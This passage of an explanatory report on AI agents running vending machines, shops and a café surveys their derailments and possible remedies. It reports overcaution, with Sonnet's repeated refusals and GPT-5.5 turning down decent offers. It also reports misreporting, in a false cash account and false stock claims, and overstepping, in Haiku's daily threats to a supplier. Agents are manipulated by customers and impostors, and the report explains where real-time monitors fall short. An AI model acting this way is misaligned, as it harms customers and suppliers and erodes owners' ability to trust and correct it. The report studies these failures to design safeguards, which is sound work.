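### How much the evidence can bear

Most of the known derailments come from simulations and businesses set up by a single company, Andon Labs. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also lists Vending-Bench 2 scores, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard rather than measuring them itself. Andon Labs also sells tests to AI companies, and Anthropic was one of its first customers. That is a good reason to want replications, although it doesn't make the records false, and many of them are unflattering to Anthropic. Other groups ran the experiments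 on self-conditioning, but those experiments used sums, puzzles and household tasks instead of businesses.

The published transcripts are also a selected sample. Andon Labs' 2025 safety report prints eight examples from seven vending machines with more than 500 users, and gives no rate for any type of failure. The company's monitors were looking for misbehaviour, and customers at each location tried to trick the agents, often several times a day. Petersson told *Latent Space* that he and Backlund choose projects partly by asking what would be fun. Few people noticed Vending-Bench until someone else's post about it went viral. An uneventful run would hardly have spread that way, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often agents derail.

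Another problem with the real businesses is that each ran only once. The café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs during its months under Gemini and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5. But Gemini ran it during the opening, when newspaper coverage made demand unusual. Petersson said the conditions were too messy for a fair comparison.

### Replaying a real moment

Andon Labs partly addresses this by copying a real business at a chosen moment and continuing the copy as a simulation. The agent keeps its real history, so at first it has almost no way to notice the switch. Researchers can also repeat the same moment as often as they like with different models.

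A listener asked the Gemini radio station for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and the station played it. Andon Labs then replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some replays, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the song had historical baggage and that it should be careful, then played it anyway.

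The replays give an estimate of how often a model makes a given decision, but a rough one. A model that would play the song 5% of the time would still refuse all 25 requests in more than a quarter of such tests. The replays also measure only one decision, while a derailment can take weeks to develop. Longer replays depend more on simulated customers and give the agent more chances to notice that the customers aren't real.

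Even short replays could separate some of the causes. Researchers could copy the shop from just before Claudius invented Sarah and run it 25 times unchanged to see whether the confusion was likely or a fluke. They could then start replays from just after a real employee denied that Sarah existed, with and without Claudius's own messages about her, and count how often Claudius still insisted that she was real.

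## What has brought agents back to their task

In the original Vending-Bench, a few runs derailed and later recovered. Backlund and Petersson quote one of them, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. The harness sent it hundreds of messages to continue its mission, but they didn't help. By message 972, the agent was asking whether there was more to life than "vending machines and lost profits".

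By message 1,002 the agent was writing about itself in the third person, in brackets. In this story, "the agent" barely noticed a new email, assumed it was another shipping notice for products it couldn't get at, and checked its inbox anyway because it had nothing to lose. At message 1,081 it looked again at an email it had seen before, and this time it noticed that the email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It told the sub-agent to restock, which worked, and the machine made some sales.

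The agent seems to have known for a while that it had products somewhere, but it was mistaken about the order of events. It had tried to stock the machine, failed, and concluded that the goods were out of reach. The date showed that the goods came after that attempt, so the failure was not evidence that they were still out of reach. This single fact came from the simulation rather than from the agent's own writing.

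The fact was not enough by itself, because the agent had already read the email at least once without drawing the conclusion. The storytelling may have helped. An agent that has announced the end of its business has little reason to check its email, but a character in a story has to do something next, and stories often give people who have lost hope a reason to carry on. One run can't show whether this mattered, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's equally theatrical refusals did not bring it back to its task. An agent can also recover without a true fact. An April Fool's joke that never happened helped Claudius stop claiming to be human.

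### The $1 Cybertruck

A question from outside had a similar effect on the Claude Sonnet 4 agent that held the "Happy Hour" sale. Even expensive special orders cost $1 during the sale, and the agent added the Tesla Cybertruck to an order that already included three tungsten cubes, bringing the total to $14.

The agent was also starting each message with two scores out of ten, one for trust and one for business, because a customer had asked it to. It gave ten out of ten for both to the customer who bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more interested in these scores than in profits.

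When someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent finally compared its costs with its revenue. It sent Andon Labs an "urgent financial alert" and eventually cancelled the orders.

The correction was only partial. The agent recognized that its prices were ruinous, but in the same alert it described the $1,000 for the credit as a major injection of cash that was saving it from bankruptcy. No cash had come in, because the agent had let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

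Andon Labs finds that it helps to remind an agent of its profit goal and ask it to consider whether its plan is feasible. The company's employees and some well-meaning customers did this to counter the people asking for favours. The company doesn't report how often this worked or how long the effect lasted.

The wording of a reminder probably matters. Vending-Bench's automatic line was also a reminder, and it didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent with the Cybertruck could answer the question about viability only by adding up the costs it had been ignoring. Andon Labs also sends its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, mainly so that people can see what the agents are thinking. But an agent that thinks its business has closed could reflect on the closure every day without finding out that it is wrong.

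### Looking things up before answering

In the first phase of Project Vend, when asked for a new product, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery time. For the second phase, Anthropic told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. Anthropic sums up the lesson as "bureaucracy matters" and counts this change among those that helped most.

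The order of the steps matters. If Claudius quotes $15 before it looks anything up, the quote becomes part of its history and the customer expects it to honor that price. If it looks first, the supplier's price is already in its history when it writes the quote.

Anthropic also gave Claudius several new tools:

- a customer database for keeping track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders
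- a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item
- a web browser for checking prices and delivery information
- a way to set reminders for itself
- payment links, so that it could collect the money before it ordered anything

Some of these measures depend more on the agent than others. Claudius has to set reminders and check the database on its own initiative, but it sees an item's cost whenever it reads the stock list, even if it wasn't looking for it. A payment link protects the shop even when Claudius has misjudged a customer, as long as Claudius waits for the money.

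After these changes, money-losing weeks largely disappeared. It is hard to tell which change was responsible, because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup, moved Claudius to better models and opened new machines. The improvement was also in trading, and Claudius's identity crisis over the blazer had lasted only about a day anyway, so the calmer second phase is weak evidence that a customer database prevents such crises.

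Customers could still influence Claudius in ways the tools didn't address. Anthropic's staff persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This was harmless, but the scores in the Happy Hour messages began the same way, with a customer asking for a small addition to every message. The agent then read those scores repeatedly, while its messages didn't show the day's profit.

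### Approval and monitoring

Andon Labs and Anthropic both required a person to approve purchases. This protected one shop after someone posing as an Andon Labs employee persuaded its agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each, because nobody placed the order. Approval works against many kinds of false belief because the reviewer can reject a bad order without knowing what caused the mistake.

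A refusal alone doesn't correct the agent's assumptions, so the agent may try again in another way. A refusal that includes a fact, such as how many cans are already in storage, gives the agent a reason to change its plan. Waiting for a person can also make things worse. One manager agent wrote about a "nuclear" payment crisis while waiting for people to make refunds.

Approving purchases also doesn't stop harmful emails, such as the threats Haiku sent its supplier every day. A person could check every outgoing action that affects other people, as Willison (2026) recommends. That would cover threats, reports to the police and Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails, and would probably prevent more harm to outsiders than any other remedy here. But it would take up a lot of someone's day, and an owner who has to read every email may not find the agent worth using.

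Other models can do some of the reading. Andon Labs uses them to monitor its agents, but the ones that work in real time get too little of the history to check whether a claim is true. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that an order has arrived, the message looks normal to a monitor without access to the stock list. Andon Labs therefore also has a reasoning model review much longer stretches of the records afterwards. This can catch more errors, but by then the customer has had the wrong answer for some time.

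### Clearing the history

If an agent's own errors keep it off task, removing them from the text it reads should help. The experiments on failed tool calls and household tasks support this, since small models did better when researchers deleted or rewrote the failures. Doing the same for an agent that runs a shop is harder because the same history contains the shop's orders, debts and promises.

Vending-Bench already cleared part of the history, crudely, by dropping the oldest text as new text came in. This didn't help Haiku. Its context window was full after 32 days on average, and its dispute with Adrian Everett lasted at least 77 days, so the original order had probably dropped out long before the end. But Haiku repeated its accusation in a new email every day, which kept the belief in the window.

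A summary written by the agent would have the same problem. Haiku would have summarised its situation as a theft, and Sonnet would have written that its business was dead. A safer reset would rebuild the history from business records: the bank balance, the goods in storage, the open orders with their dates, and the condition that really ends the run. It could leave out the agent's own commentary. The agent would lose some useful reasoning but could work out its plans again, as long as the reset kept facts it can't work out, such as a supplier's address.

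The harness would also need a rule for when to step in. A few lines of software could have detected o3-mini's repeated replies more than 1,200 messages before the run ended. Sonnet kept rewording its refusals, so a search for repeated text might have missed them, but a count of replies without tool calls would have caught them.

Haiku would have passed both tests, because its emails were new and it used a tool to send them. A limit on messages about the same order might have worked, or a rule that the agent must check its inventory before accusing a supplier. That rule might annoy an owner whose supplier really is a thief, but checking the stock list takes a few simulated minutes and would strengthen the owner's case.

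### A new model at the café

The owner of a business can also replace the model. Andon Labs did this at its Stockholm café around June 2026, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5. Under Gemini, the café had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in about $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. PBS's *The barista is human* reported that by May the café had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000, though Landymore writes that Andon Labs hoped this was a temporary effect of setup costs.

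A chart Petersson presented at a conference shows that the café had recovered a little of its loss by the end of June, after the change. The publicity around the opening makes this a poor comparison of the two models.

The publicity brought in money. PYMNTS reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first 14 days. One man paid $952 for 300 QR codes, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. A café gets few offers like that once it is out of the news. The codes also confuse the accounts, because the café received the money while Gemini was running it but bore the cost of each code when somebody redeemed it, perhaps after GPT-5.5 had taken over.

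Gemini was also at a disadvantage because it had to buy the café's initial stock and guess how much bread a new café would need while customer numbers fluctuated. GPT-5.5 inherited a café that was already stocked, presumably with many of the 6,000 napkins. So Gemini had higher income and higher costs than in an ordinary month, and the profit figures can't separate these effects from its skill.

Counting particular mistakes would give a fairer comparison. Under Gemini, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. Publicity can make it hard to know how much to order, but it doesn't change when orders are due. If GPT-5.5 missed no deadlines over the same length of time, that would be decent evidence of an improvement.

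The models did differ in how they treated customers. Gemini was replaced partly because it helped with the 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 was sometimes too wary, as with the influencer's offer. Petersson assumes that OpenAI trained the model hard to resist manipulation. A café manager has to tell tricks from decent offers, because refusing both prevents losses from the tricks but also gives up the money the decent offers would bring in.

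Despite the change, the café was still not making a profit in November 2026, as Tuutti reported. Refusing silly discounts helps only a little when a café has so few customers.

Problems in the notes or the harness also carry over to a new model. Andon Market ran on three Claude models in turn between March and late June, but Luna's rule about lateness stayed forgotten until a person asked about it in July. At the Grok radio station, the new model stopped using the old model's phrases but soon got stuck on one of its own.

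### Matching remedies to problems

Few of these remedies have had a proper test in a business. The table separates those with some evidence from those that are only plausible.

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about stock | Check storage and delivery dates before restocking | Some: Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered this way, and models in experiments usually followed a current record once they saw it |
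| Imagined closure | State the balance and the real condition for failure in the automatic message | Plausible: a plain description of the facts helped agents with household tasks |
| Forgotten rule or promise | Have a person or an alarm send the agent back to its notes | Some for a person, from Luna's handbook; plausible for an alarm |
| Escalation | Ask a question that needs figures, and approve outgoing emails | Some for the question, from the Happy Hour; plausible for threats |
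| Identity confusion | Remove false statements from the agent's instructions | Plausible: Claudius recovered without any such change |
| Weak manager | Separate the agents' roles and name a safety lead | Some: a safety lead helped teams writing software, and Clothius did well with a separate role |

The evidence is strongest for the safety lead, because researchers compared teams with and without one. For most of the other entries, the only evidence is that a single agent improved afterward, and it might have improved anyway.

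Cost will also affect which remedies owners choose. At Andon Market, Luna's tokens cost $15,744 between early March and late June, while the shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales. That is about $31 in tokens per sale, before rent, wages or goods. A second model that reads everything Luna writes would add to the bill. Having the harness print the bank balance, stock and open orders at the top of each day would cost very little, and the agent would see them even if it didn't suspect a problem.
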